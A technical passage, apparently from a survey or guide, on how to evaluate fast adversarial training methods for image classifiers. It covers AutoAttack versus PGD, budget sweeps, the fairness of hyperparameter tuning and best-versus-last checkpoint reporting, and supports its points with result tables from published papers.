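Adding more steps or restarts to PGD brings diminishing returns. In Pan and Yao's results, LIET's accuracy falls by only 0.72 points between PGD-10 and PGD-50, then by another 5.98 under AutoAttack. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) ran fifty-step PGD with 1,000 restarts on one network. Even after these 50,000 steps per image, the network's accuracy levelled off above its accuracy under AutoAttack.

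*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes PGD's shortcomings mainly to its fixed step size and its loss function. With a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. The best step size also differs between networks, so using one value for all of them may test some harder than others.

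### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

| Attack | What it does | Runs per image | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | raises the cross-entropy loss | 1 | 100 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 | 100 |
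| Square Attack | makes random changes, using only the network's output scores | 1 | 5,000 queries |

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The step size starts at twice the budget, and APGD considers halving it after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best perturbation found so far. This lets the early steps explore the whole budget and the later ones refine the result.

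The change of loss matters more. PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss shrinks as p approaches 1 and can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction. Suppose the three highest class scores are 10, 7 and 4, with the correct class first and the other classes negligible. Then p is about 0.95, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but p rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes zero.

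The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) removes this weakness by dividing one difference between scores by another:

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of a wrong class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

z_y is the score of the correct class. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. DLR becomes positive once the network misclassifies the image.

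Croce and Hein tested both changes, the DLR loss and APGD's adaptive step size, on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With DLR, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered the average by four to five points, and the adaptive step size lowered it by one to two.

Croce and Hein's tests included the networks that Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack. The table compares them with PGD-trained networks from Madry and colleagues, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

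| Network | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-step | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| MNIST, one-step | 86.68% | 86.34% | 88.28% | 83.07% | 82.93% |
| MNIST, PGD | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the one-step network leads by 1.15 points under the cross-entropy attack but trails by 0.83 points under AutoAttack. The ranking therefore depends on the attack, although neither gap measures the training method alone because the two networks have different architectures. On MNIST, the originally reported scores differed by 0.85 points (88.77% and 89.62%). AutoAttack widens the gap to 5.57 points, mainly because of Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

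AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences, and the gap was more than ten points for 13 of them. Its strength comes from combining different attacks. On at least one network, the accuracy measured with APGD-CE alone was 89 points higher than with the strongest attack, whereas with targeted APGD-DLR it was never more than 12 points higher.

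This thoroughness takes a lot of computation, with 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for an image that withstands every attack. PGD-10 on the benchmark's 1,000 validation images needs 10,000 gradient computations, about a tenth of the passes in one epoch of FGSM training, so an experimenter can run it after every epoch. AutoAttack on the same images could take as much computation as nineteen epochs, so experimenters usually save it for the final test.

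### How SSAT and PGD training change places

SSAT chooses a perturbation size for each training image instead of always using the full budget. The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using Pan and Yao's results.

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-50 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 |
| PGD-AT-WA | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 |
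| N-FGSM | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.30 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 |
| Free-AT | 49.32% | 48.83% | 44.34% | 4.49 |
| PGD-AT | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 |
| FGSM | 42.99% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 5.21 |

SSAT is more accurate than PGD-AT under PGD-50 but less accurate under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack reduces SSAT's accuracy by about a quarter, but PGD-AT's by only 4%. Seed variation cannot explain the reversal, because the standard deviation under AutoAttack is 1.55 points for SSAT and 0.08 for PGD-AT. Adding PGD steps makes the comparison more misleading, as SSAT's lead grows from 4.05 points under PGD-10 to 5.15 under PGD-50.

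CR Attack, the benchmark's other strong attack, agrees with AutoAttack, giving 38.32% for SSAT and 44.50% for PGD-AT. The pattern fits partial gradient masking, but Pan and Yao do not report scores for AutoAttack's four component attacks, which would help show whether the loss or the gradients made PGD overestimate robustness. The effect also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT leads SSAT under both attacks, and the two drop by similar amounts, 4.38 and 4.27 points.

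LIET, N-FGSM, Free-AT and FGSM, by contrast, keep the same order under every attack in the benchmark. Their drops are similar, and each leads the next by more than two points. Seventeen of the nineteen fast methods drop by 4.45 to 6.33 points, and the other two, SSAT and ELLE, have results that vary greatly between seeds. PGD-50 can therefore separate most of these methods when they are several points apart, but a lead of less than about two points can disappear or reverse under AutoAttack.

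*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a larger drop in robust accuracy for its one-step method on a larger network, from 51.31% under PGD-50 to 42.43% under AutoAttack.

The choice of attack matters most when comparing one-step methods with multi-step training. PGD-AT-WA ranks eighth under PGD-50, 1.80 points behind LIET, but first under AutoAttack, half a point ahead of LIET. A researcher who tested only with PGD-50 could conclude that several one-step methods had overtaken PGD training.

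### What to state alongside a score

A PGD score is repeatable only if the report gives the budget, the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the loss and the number of test images. Pan and Yao give the number of steps for their PGD attacks but not the step size or the restarts. The standard version of AutoAttack fixes every attack setting except the budget, so its name and the budget are enough to identify the attack.

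The number of test images limits the precision of the score. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 points with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Testing two methods on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but 1,000 images are still a poor basis for claiming a lead of 0.2 points.

The report should also say that the network was in evaluation mode. In training mode, batch-normalisation layers use statistics from the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch and on the attacks against them. In evaluation mode, the layers use stored statistics, so each image gets a fixed prediction. Those statistics must match the weights being tested. Pan recomputed them from 4,096 training images before analysing averaged weights.

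PGD-50 is still worth reporting beside AutoAttack, because an unusually large gap between them suggests gradient masking. During development, running only the two APGD attacks saves time. On Pan's networks, leaving out FAB and Square Attack changed the score by at most 0.02 points. The final test should still include all four attacks, as the MNIST results show.

### When AutoAttack is not enough

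Adding other general-purpose attacks to AutoAttack barely changes the measured robust accuracy of ordinary networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a larger version of AutoAttack lowered it by 0.08 points and took more than five times as much compute. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, adding a multi-targeted attack lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02 points. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and all these attacks could miss the same perturbations.

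Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any classifier that has zero gradients, makes random choices, or solves an optimisation problem for each prediction, because standard attacks can fail on these classifiers. Most one-step methods change only the training, so the network has none of these features. If a method does add randomness at test time, the attack has to average over it. Croce and Hein averaged twenty gradients at every APGD step and repeated the evaluation five times.

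AutoAttack can still overestimate the robust accuracy of a network outside these groups. One warning sign is that Square Attack, which uses only output scores, lowers accuracy more than the attacks that use gradients. On one published defence, targeted APGD-DLR left 32.34% accuracy, Square Attack left 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack left 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Such a network needs an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for that particular defence. If any outside attack lowers a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, RobustBench lists the lower figure as well.

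## How should methods be compared across attack budgets?

The FastAT Benchmark ranks its methods at a single budget, 8/255. A larger budget gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from. The loss can also curve more over this larger range, which makes a one-step training attack less accurate. The gaps between training methods therefore change with the budget, and several methods fail completely once it is large enough.

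### Two ways to vary the budget

The budget matters twice, once in the training attack and once in the test attack. Let θ(ε) be the weights that a method produces when it trains with budget ε, and let R(θ, ε) be the robust accuracy of weights θ under a test attack with budget ε. An experimenter can then draw two different curves:

matched sweep: R(θ(ε), ε) for ε = 2/255, 4/255, 6/255, …

fixed-network sweep: R(θ(8/255), ε) for ε = 2/255, 4/255, 6/255, …

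In a matched sweep, the experimenter trains a separate network at each budget and tests it at that same budget. This design is the one to use for comparing training methods, because the curve shows how well a method works as the inner maximisation gets harder. In a fixed-network sweep, the experimenter trains a network at one budget and tests it at many. This shows how robust the network is to attackers weaker or stronger than the one it trained against. Anyone deploying the network needs to know this, since real attackers need not keep to the training budget.

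Testing one trained network at several budgets also checks the test attack. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so the network's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the test budget grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed perturbations that would have fooled the network. Teymourian and colleagues measured such a rise when they attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes.

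In a matched sweep, robust accuracy can rise with the attack budget because each point belongs to a different network. In the CIFAR-10 results of de Jorge and colleagues, MultiGrad, a one-step method that computes gradients at three random points, scored 9.55% at 14/255 and 16.35% at 16/255. Some runs collapsed at each budget, which made the averages erratic.

The two designs can also lead to different conclusions about whether a method works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), found that plain FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 only up to 6/255. They then trained FGSM with a step of 7/255 and tested it at 8/255, stopping each run early to avoid collapse. It reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step of 8/255, but was still worse than PGD training. Someone who needs robustness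 at 8/255 can therefore train FGSM at a slightly smaller budget, although a matched sweep would record FGSM as a failure at 8/255.

Training at a budget above the test budget can raise robust accuracy too. De Jorge and colleagues trained networks at three budgets and tested them at 8/255. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. ZeroGrad is a one-step method that ignores the smallest components of the gradient.

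| Method, tested at 8/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 81.90% / 48.14% | 73.29% / 50.60% | 61.30% / 46.67% |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% / 48.12% | 71.46% / 50.23% | 63.18% / 46.46% |
| MultiGrad | 82.33% / 47.29% | 75.28% / 50.00% | 71.42% / 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 82.62% / 47.08% | 78.11% / 46.43% | 75.42% / 45.63% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.05% / 46.08% | 65.22% / 0.00% | 76.66% / 0.00% |

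With the larger training budget, GradAlign gains 2.46 points of robust accuracy but loses 8.61 points of clean accuracy. A researcher who trained a new method at 12/255 and its competitors at 8/255 could therefore report a two-point lead that came entirely from the budget. A comparison has to state both budgets, even when they are equal.

### The GradAlign and N-FGSM sweeps

The two best-known matched sweeps come from the papers that introduced GradAlign and N-FGSM. For GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every multiple of 1/255 up to 16/255. They also went up to 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. They used five seeds because robust accuracy can vary widely between runs at large budgets. For N-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues tested only the even multiples over the same range, with three seeds, but added CIFAR-100 and a larger network,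 WideResNet28-10.

Both groups attacked the trained networks with PGD-50-10. Training lasted 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN for every method except Free-AT, which needs longer. The table gives the robust accuracies, in percent, that de Jorge and colleagues measured for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with budgets in units of 1/255.

| Method | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
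| FGSM | 79.35 | 67.11 | 56.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-RS | 78.64 | 66.12 | 54.87 | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free-AT | 74.27 | 62.47 | 53.18 | 46.03 | 39.87 | 22.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ZeroGrad | 79.36 | 67.32 | 56.14 | 47.08 | 37.58 | 27.41 | 21.29 | 13.06 |
| MultiGrad | 79.34 | 66.81 | 56.02 | 47.29 | 40.11 | 33.87 | 9.55 | 16.35 |
| GradAlign | 79.16 | 67.13 | 56.27 | 48.14 | 40.75 | 34.51 | 30.36 | 26.64 |
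| N-FGSM | 79.43 | 67.09 | 56.62 | 48.12 | 41.56 | 36.43 | 32.11 | 27.67 |
| PGD-2 | 79.55 | 67.62 | 57.39 | 49.58 | 43.30 | 38.13 | 22.89 | 9.60 |
| PGD-10 | 79.47 | 68.29 | 58.85 | 51.33 | 45.02 | 39.93 | 36.02 | 32.22 |

The methods perform similarly at small budgets. At 4/255, plain FGSM is level with GradAlign and N-FGSM and only 1.18 points behind ten-step PGD training. At 10/255, however, scores range from zero to 45.02%. Starting at 14/255, even two-step PGD training breaks down in some runs.

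The sweeps agree on where the fastest methods fail. In both, FGSM works at 6/255, and FGSM-RS works at 8/255 but scores zero at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who used a finer grid, found that FGSM-RS still works at 9/255. The main text of the N-FGSM paper reports that FGSM-RS fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is true for the larger network but not for PreActResNet-18.

The failure point depends on the dataset and the network as well as the method. The next table gives the first even-numbered budget at which average robust accuracy dropped sharply in the runs of de Jorge and colleagues, with the average at that budget in brackets. Averages well above zero mean that some runs kept part of their robustness.

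| Dataset | Network | FGSM | FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 (0.00%) | 10/255 (0.00%) |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet28-10 | 6/255 (38.69%) | 8/255 (0.00%) |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 6/255 (10.93%) | 8/255 (0.01%) |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet28-10 | 6/255 (0.00%) | 8/255 (0.00%) |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | 4/255 (13.61%) | 6/255 (0.11%) |
| SVHN | WideResNet28-10 | 4/255 (31.53%) | 6/255 (0.53%) |

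In every row, the random start raises the budget at which FGSM fails by one grid step, or 2/255. On the older VGG-16 network, plain FGSM still reached 44.00% at 8/255 and failed only at 10/255. The claim that FGSM fails at 8/255 therefore holds for one network on one dataset.

Single-step methods fall further behind multi-step training as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM trails PGD-10 training by 0.04 points at 2/255, 3.21 at 8/255 and 4.55 at 16/255. On SVHN the gap widens much faster, from 0.50 points at 2/255 to 11.52 at 12/255, but on CIFAR-100 it stays close to two points from 8/255 upwards. De Jorge and colleagues expected some widening, because the space of possible perturbations grows with the budget and ten steps can explore more of it than one. Stopping FGSM-RS before it collapses does not close the gap. At 16/255, early-stopped FGSM-RS reached 22.24% in Andriushchenko and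 Flammarion's runs, while PGD-10 training reached 30.65%.

The multi-step reference needs a rule for setting its step size at each budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the PGD-10 step size to a fifth of the budget, while de Jorge and colleagues kept it at 2/255 throughout. Their PGD-10 scores at 8/255 were 50.48% and 51.33%, respectively, so the gap between a fast method and PGD training depends partly on who trained the reference and how.

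The choice of test attack also matters more at large budgets. De Jorge and colleagues tested N-FGSM with AutoAttack as well and got the following results on CIFAR-10.

| N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-50-10 | 79.43% | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| AutoAttack | 78.99% | 44.36% | 30.45% | 19.00% |
| Difference | 0.44 | 3.76 | 5.98 | 8.67 |

The clean accuracies reported with the two attacks differ slightly, so the networks may not be identical, but the trend is far larger than that difference. At 16/255, robust accuracy is nearly a third lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50-10. The drop is similar for N-FGSM and GradAlign, so their order barely changes. But the paper gives no AutoAttack scores for PGD-10 training, so the size of the gap between single-step and multi-step training at large budgets remains uncertain.

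### Rankings that change with the budget

Wong and colleagues compared FGSM-RS with Free-AT on ImageNet at two attack budgets, using a ResNet-50. A reader who saw the results for only one budget would draw a different conclusion from one who saw both.

| ImageNet | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 hours |
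| Free-AT | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 hours |
| FGSM-RS | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 hours |
| Free-AT | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 hours |

At 2/255, FGSM-RS and Free-AT differ by only 0.15 points in robust accuracy, and FGSM-RS looks like the better choice for anyone who can accept lower clean accuracy. At 4/255, Free-AT leads by 0.90 points in robust accuracy and 4.97 points in clean accuracy. If both tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each score has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The robust accuracy difference at 2/255 is then too small to separate the methods, while the one at 4/255 is larger than the choice of test images would explain. Wong and colleagues report no spread across runs, so the seed could still explain the difference at 4/255.

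The same two methods also change order in the CIFAR-10 sweep, which covers a wider range of budgets. FGSM-RS leads Free-AT by 4.37 points at 2/255, 3.65 at 4/255 and 1.69 at 6/255. They are 0.05 points apart at 8/255, and at 10/255 FGSM-RS falls to zero while Free-AT is at 39.87%. The shrinking lead at small budgets suggested that FGSM-RS would fall behind, but not that it would collapse.

GAT and NuAT are more relevant to current rankings because they are among the stronger methods in the FastAT Benchmark. At 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured 50.98% for GAT, 50.10% for NuAT and 48.12% for N-FGSM. At 12/255, GAT fell to 14.93% and NuAT to 17.54%, while N-FGSM fell only to 36.43%. GAT and NuAT ran with their default settings and might have held up at larger budgets with different ones. When de Jorge and colleagues added the GAT and NuAT loss terms to N-FGSM's noisier perturbations, the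 combinations worked at every budget up to 16/255 and beat plain N-FGSM by at least three percentage points at 8/255.

This matters for the benchmark, where NuAT has the highest AutoAttack score of any fast method on CIFAR-10. The recipe used there includes weight averaging, so the failure budgets could differ. Without results above 8/255, it is unclear whether NuAT works over a narrower range of budgets than the other fast methods. A budget of 8/255 is also awkward for one-step methods on CIFAR-10 because it lies between the failure points of FGSM and FGSM-RS on PreActResNet-18. Near a failure point, a modest change of network or schedule can determine whether a method scores 46% or zero.

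Large-scale results near a failure point are particularly fragile. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS drop after three epochs, while that of plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with robust accuracy of 0.08% for FGSM and 16.49% for FGSM-RS. De Jorge and colleagues left out the image resizing in the original ImageNet recipe, which may explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion warned that repeating their ImageNet runs over several seeds would take too much computation, so the difference may also be due to chance.

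### Tuning at each budget

Some methods have a setting that must change with the budget, such as λ, the penalty weight in GradAlign. If λ is too small, the network collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published a different λ for each budget, which they chose using PreActResNet-18.

De Jorge and colleagues reused these λ values with WideResNet28-10. The values worked well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the network collapsed at budgets from 6/255 to 12/255, though not at 14/255 or 16/255. They prevented the collapse by training at each failing budget with the λ intended for a budget 2/255 larger.

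On SVHN, none of the settings tried was competitive from 6/255 upwards. Both the default λ and a λ one quarter larger produced networks close to a constant classifier, which gives every image the same label. Reducing the step to 0.75ε helped at some budgets, but in every configuration at least one seed still ended as a constant classifier. The published averages at 6/255, 68.36% clean accuracy (standard deviation 34.49 points) and 39.53% robust accuracy, mix runs that learned the task with runs that did not.

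This result is evidence of how hard GradAlign is to tune on a new network, not proof that it fails on SVHN. With PreActResNet-18, GradAlign reached 57.34% at 6/255, close to N-FGSM's 58.42%. De Jorge and colleagues say that a good configuration may exist. They also judged that the networks were underfitting, which usually calls for a weaker penalty, yet they report trying only stronger ones and smaller steps. A table should label the result as evidence of tuning difficulty and give the number of settings tried.

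N-FGSM needed less adjustment because its default noise range and step size are proportional to the budget ε, but its developers still changed some settings. On WideResNet28-10, they raised the noise to 4ε at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and reduced the step to 8/255 at the two largest SVHN budgets. On ImageNet at 6/255, they used a step of 4/255 and a learning-rate schedule they had found by accident while debugging. They also tried the schedule on FGSM and FGSM-RS, but neither improved. N-FGSM led FGSM-RS by 0.63 points at that budget, a small margin given that only N-FGSM had settings chosen for it.

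De Jorge and colleagues did not tune the other baselines equally. They ran FGSM-RS and Free-AT with the settings that Wong and colleagues recommended. For ZeroGrad, which had no recommended settings, de Jorge and colleagues searched at every budget on every dataset and kept the setting with the highest robust accuracy. For N-FGSM they also considered clean accuracy. A step of 1.25ε would have raised its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.12% to 49.77% but lowered its clean accuracy from 80.58% to 76.49%, and they kept the smaller step. Using the same selection rule for ZeroGrad and N-FGSM would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

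A baseline's developers publish settings only for the budgets, networks and datasets they tried. For any other case, whoever runs the new comparison has to tune the baseline, and has an interest in seeing it lose. Every method therefore has to get the same number of tuning trials, evaluated on held-out images, at every budget, and the experimenter should publish the whole search, including failures. Sending the results to the baseline's developers before publication takes little effort and could catch a bad setting.

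The held-out images used to choose settings should be attacked with the same budget as the final test images. De Jorge and colleagues describe their search without mentioning held-out images. If a search chooses settings by their test scores instead, it favours settings that scored well on those images by chance, and a method with more settings to try has more chances of getting such a score. The search also needs a rule for clean accuracy, such as choosing the setting with the highest robust accuracy among those that lose no more than two percentage points of clean accuracy compared with the default.

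### The case for fixed settings

Teymourian and colleagues object to tuning for each case, because a fast method saves little if its user must train it many times to find settings that work. GradAlign's compute requirements support their objection. Testing five values of its λ at eight budgets takes 40 training runs for a single seed. Each run takes three times as much compute as an FGSM run, so the total equals 120 FGSM runs, compared with eight for N-FGSM at its default settings.

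The SORA paper trained its own method with one set of values on every dataset and network, and gave each competitor the single best configuration from earlier work. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while N-FGSM reached 1.90%. The paper also searched for better settings for the competitors. For some it found none that worked on PathMNIST, and for others the settings that did work lowered accuracy on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Accuracy at a given budget also depends heavily on the dataset, since N-FGSM keeps about 44% under the same attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

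Values that are fixed across datasets may still behave differently across budgets. SORA chooses its training step from a running estimate v of how linear the loss is. If the gradient does not change along the step, v equals 1. For v below 1, the largest step is

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

and SORA draws the step for each pixel at random between zero and α*. The cap of 2ε grows with the budget, but the constant 0.02 does not. At 8/255 the step reaches its cap once v is at least 0.68, and at 16/255 only once v is at least 0.84. At 2/255 the cap applies even when v is zero, so the adaptive part of the method has almost nothing to do. Greater caution at large budgets may well be desirable, but only a matched sweep can show whether the same constant suits them all.

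The main experiments in the SORA paper (Teymourian et al.) use 8/255 unless they specify another budget, and its tables give single numbers with no spread across seeds. The supplementary experiments include changes to both the training budget and the test budget. However, the evidence for the headline claim that one set of values works everywhere comes mainly from different datasets and networks at 8/255, with much less from different budgets.

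### Why clean accuracy belongs at every budget

Clean accuracy is the same at every budget in a fixed-network sweep, but in a matched sweep, which trains a new network for each budget, it falls steeply as the budget grows. In the CIFAR-10 runs of de Jorge and colleagues, clean accuracy under PGD-10 training fell from 91.25% at 2/255 to 80.71% at 8/255 and 62.11% at 16/255.

Methods can take very different positions on this trade-off. At 16/255, N-FGSM has 63.18% clean and 27.67% robust accuracy, while ZeroGrad has 75.42% and 13.06%. If an attacker alters a share q of the images, chosen at random, overall accuracy is

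(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

ZeroGrad gives more correct answers than N-FGSM if the attacker alters less than 46% of the images (q < 0.46), and fewer if the attacker alters more. A plot of robust accuracy alone would make N-FGSM look twice as good, regardless of the share of altered images the user expects.

The constant classifier is the limiting case, because no perturbation can change its prediction. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy at every budget and under every attack. Both equal the share of test images in the class it always predicts, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 20% on SVHN, where the digit 1 is the most common. This is enough to distort the ranking in the SVHN results for WideResNet28-10 at 12/255. RandAlpha in the table is a simple baseline that shrinks the FGSM-RS perturbation by a random factor.

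| SVHN at 12/255, WideResNet28-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.52% | 22.43% |
| GradAlign | 19.53% | 18.13% |
| RandAlpha | 93.96% | 11.10% |
| ZeroGrad | 89.80% | 9.33% |

GradAlign ranks second among these methods by robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy shows that its networks had learned almost nothing. N-FGSM leads GradAlign by 4.30 points in robust accuracy but by 68 points in clean accuracy.

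Every method must approach this limit if the budget grows large enough. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that image one label, which is right for only one class, so no training method can beat the constant classifier. At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM has already fallen much of the way to this limit, with 40.16% clean and 15.30% robust accuracy. A horizontal line on the plot at the constant classifier's accuracy lets readers see how much of a score reflects learning.

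Clean accuracy cannot replace the robust accuracy curve for detecting collapse. When FGSM collapsed between 6/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy rose from 85.58% to 86.41%. FGSM-RS at 14/255, however, averaged only 43.59% clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Full curves take up space, and readers often want a single figure for each method. Two candidates are the average robust accuracy over the sweep and the largest budget at which no run collapsed. The table shows both, calculated from CIFAR-10 results for PreActResNet-18, with the average taken over two ranges of budgets. In the last column, collapse is inferred from the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

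| Method | Average, 2/255 to 12/255 | Average, 2/255 to 16/255 | Largest tested budget without collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 57.15% | 51.39% | 16/255 |
| PGD-2 | 55.93% | 46.01% | 12/255 |
| N-FGSM | 54.88% | 48.63% | 16/255 |
| GradAlign | 54.33% | 47.87% | 16/255 |
| MultiGrad | 53.91% | 43.67% | 12/255 |
| ZeroGrad | 52.48% | 43.66% | 16/255 |
| Free-AT | 49.80% | 37.35% | 10/255 |
| FGSM-RS | 40.95% | 30.71% | 8/255 |
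| FGSM | 33.80% | 25.35% | 6/255 |

The average depends on where the sweep ends. PGD-2 beats N-FGSM over the shorter range but loses by 2.62 points over the longer one, so an author who knows where a competing method fails can choose a range that favors their own. Methods with nearly the same average can also behave differently at individual budgets. MultiGrad and ZeroGrad differ by only 0.01 points over the full range, but MultiGrad is 6.46 points better at 12/255 and collapses at larger budgets, while ZeroGrad declines steadily.

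The largest budget without collapse is easier to interpret, and it is a practical guide to how far a method can be trusted. But it does not measure how robust the network is. ZeroGrad and N-FGSM both avoid collapse up to 16/255, yet at that budget ZeroGrad has less than half of N-FGSM's robust accuracy, and a constant classifier would avoid collapse at any budget. The figure also depends on the spacing of the sweep. For FGSM-RS, it is 8/255 on the even grid and 9/255 on the finer one. More seeds can only lower it, because each extra run is another chance to see a collapse.

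Neither the largest working budget nor an average across budgets can replace the curve of clean and robust accuracy. The largest working budget is useful alongside the curve if the paper gives the grid of budgets tested, the number of seeds and the definition of collapse. An average is safe only if the researchers fixed its range of budgets before seeing the results.

The main obstacle to full curves is computation. The experiments in the N-FGSM paper took roughly 2,500 GPU hours in total. A group with less compute could retrain at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 only. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, those three budgets would have been enough to reveal the failures of FGSM, FGSM-RS and Free-AT and to show N-FGSM's gap to PGD-10 training growing from 1.20 to 3.50 points. They would not have revealed the breakdown of MultiGrad and PGD-2 at 14/255.

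## Does it matter whether the best or the last checkpoint is reported?

Training produces a different network after every epoch, so a robust accuracy score depends on which checkpoint the experimenter tests. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rice and colleagues found a gap of 8.2 points between the best and last checkpoints of one PGD training run. That is nearly forty times the 0.21 points that separate the three strongest one-step methods in the FastAT Benchmark.

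### How much robustness is lost after the peak

Rice and colleagues measured this loss on four datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten twice. They used the same schedule for SVHN but started at 0.01. For ImageNet, they continued training a robust network that another group had released.

Their paper reports robust error, which on CIFAR-10 was 51.4% at the end of PGD training and 43.2% at the best checkpoint. The table converts all their figures to accuracies. The last two columns give the clean accuracy of the same two checkpoints.

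| Dataset and training | Budget | Best robust | Last robust | Loss | Clean at best | Clean at last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 46.3% | 40.2% | 6.1 | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
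| ImageNet, PGD | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% | 49.5% |

"Last" here means the average over the final five epochs. The paper's standard deviations are also computed over those five epochs of a single run, not over several seeds. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation for PGD training was only 0.41 points, so the 8.2-point loss is a real decline within that run. On ImageNet, it was 8.87 points, so the final figure there is much less certain.

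Except on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so an experimenter who watches only clean accuracy won't notice the drop. A larger network does not remove the problem either. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy improved to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the last, still a gap of seven points.

### The re-examination of TRADES

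TRADES, the best-known improvement on PGD training at the time, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end of a 200-epoch schedule and found that this figure depended on using an early checkpoint. In their run, robust error fell to 44.1% and then rose to 50.6% by the end.

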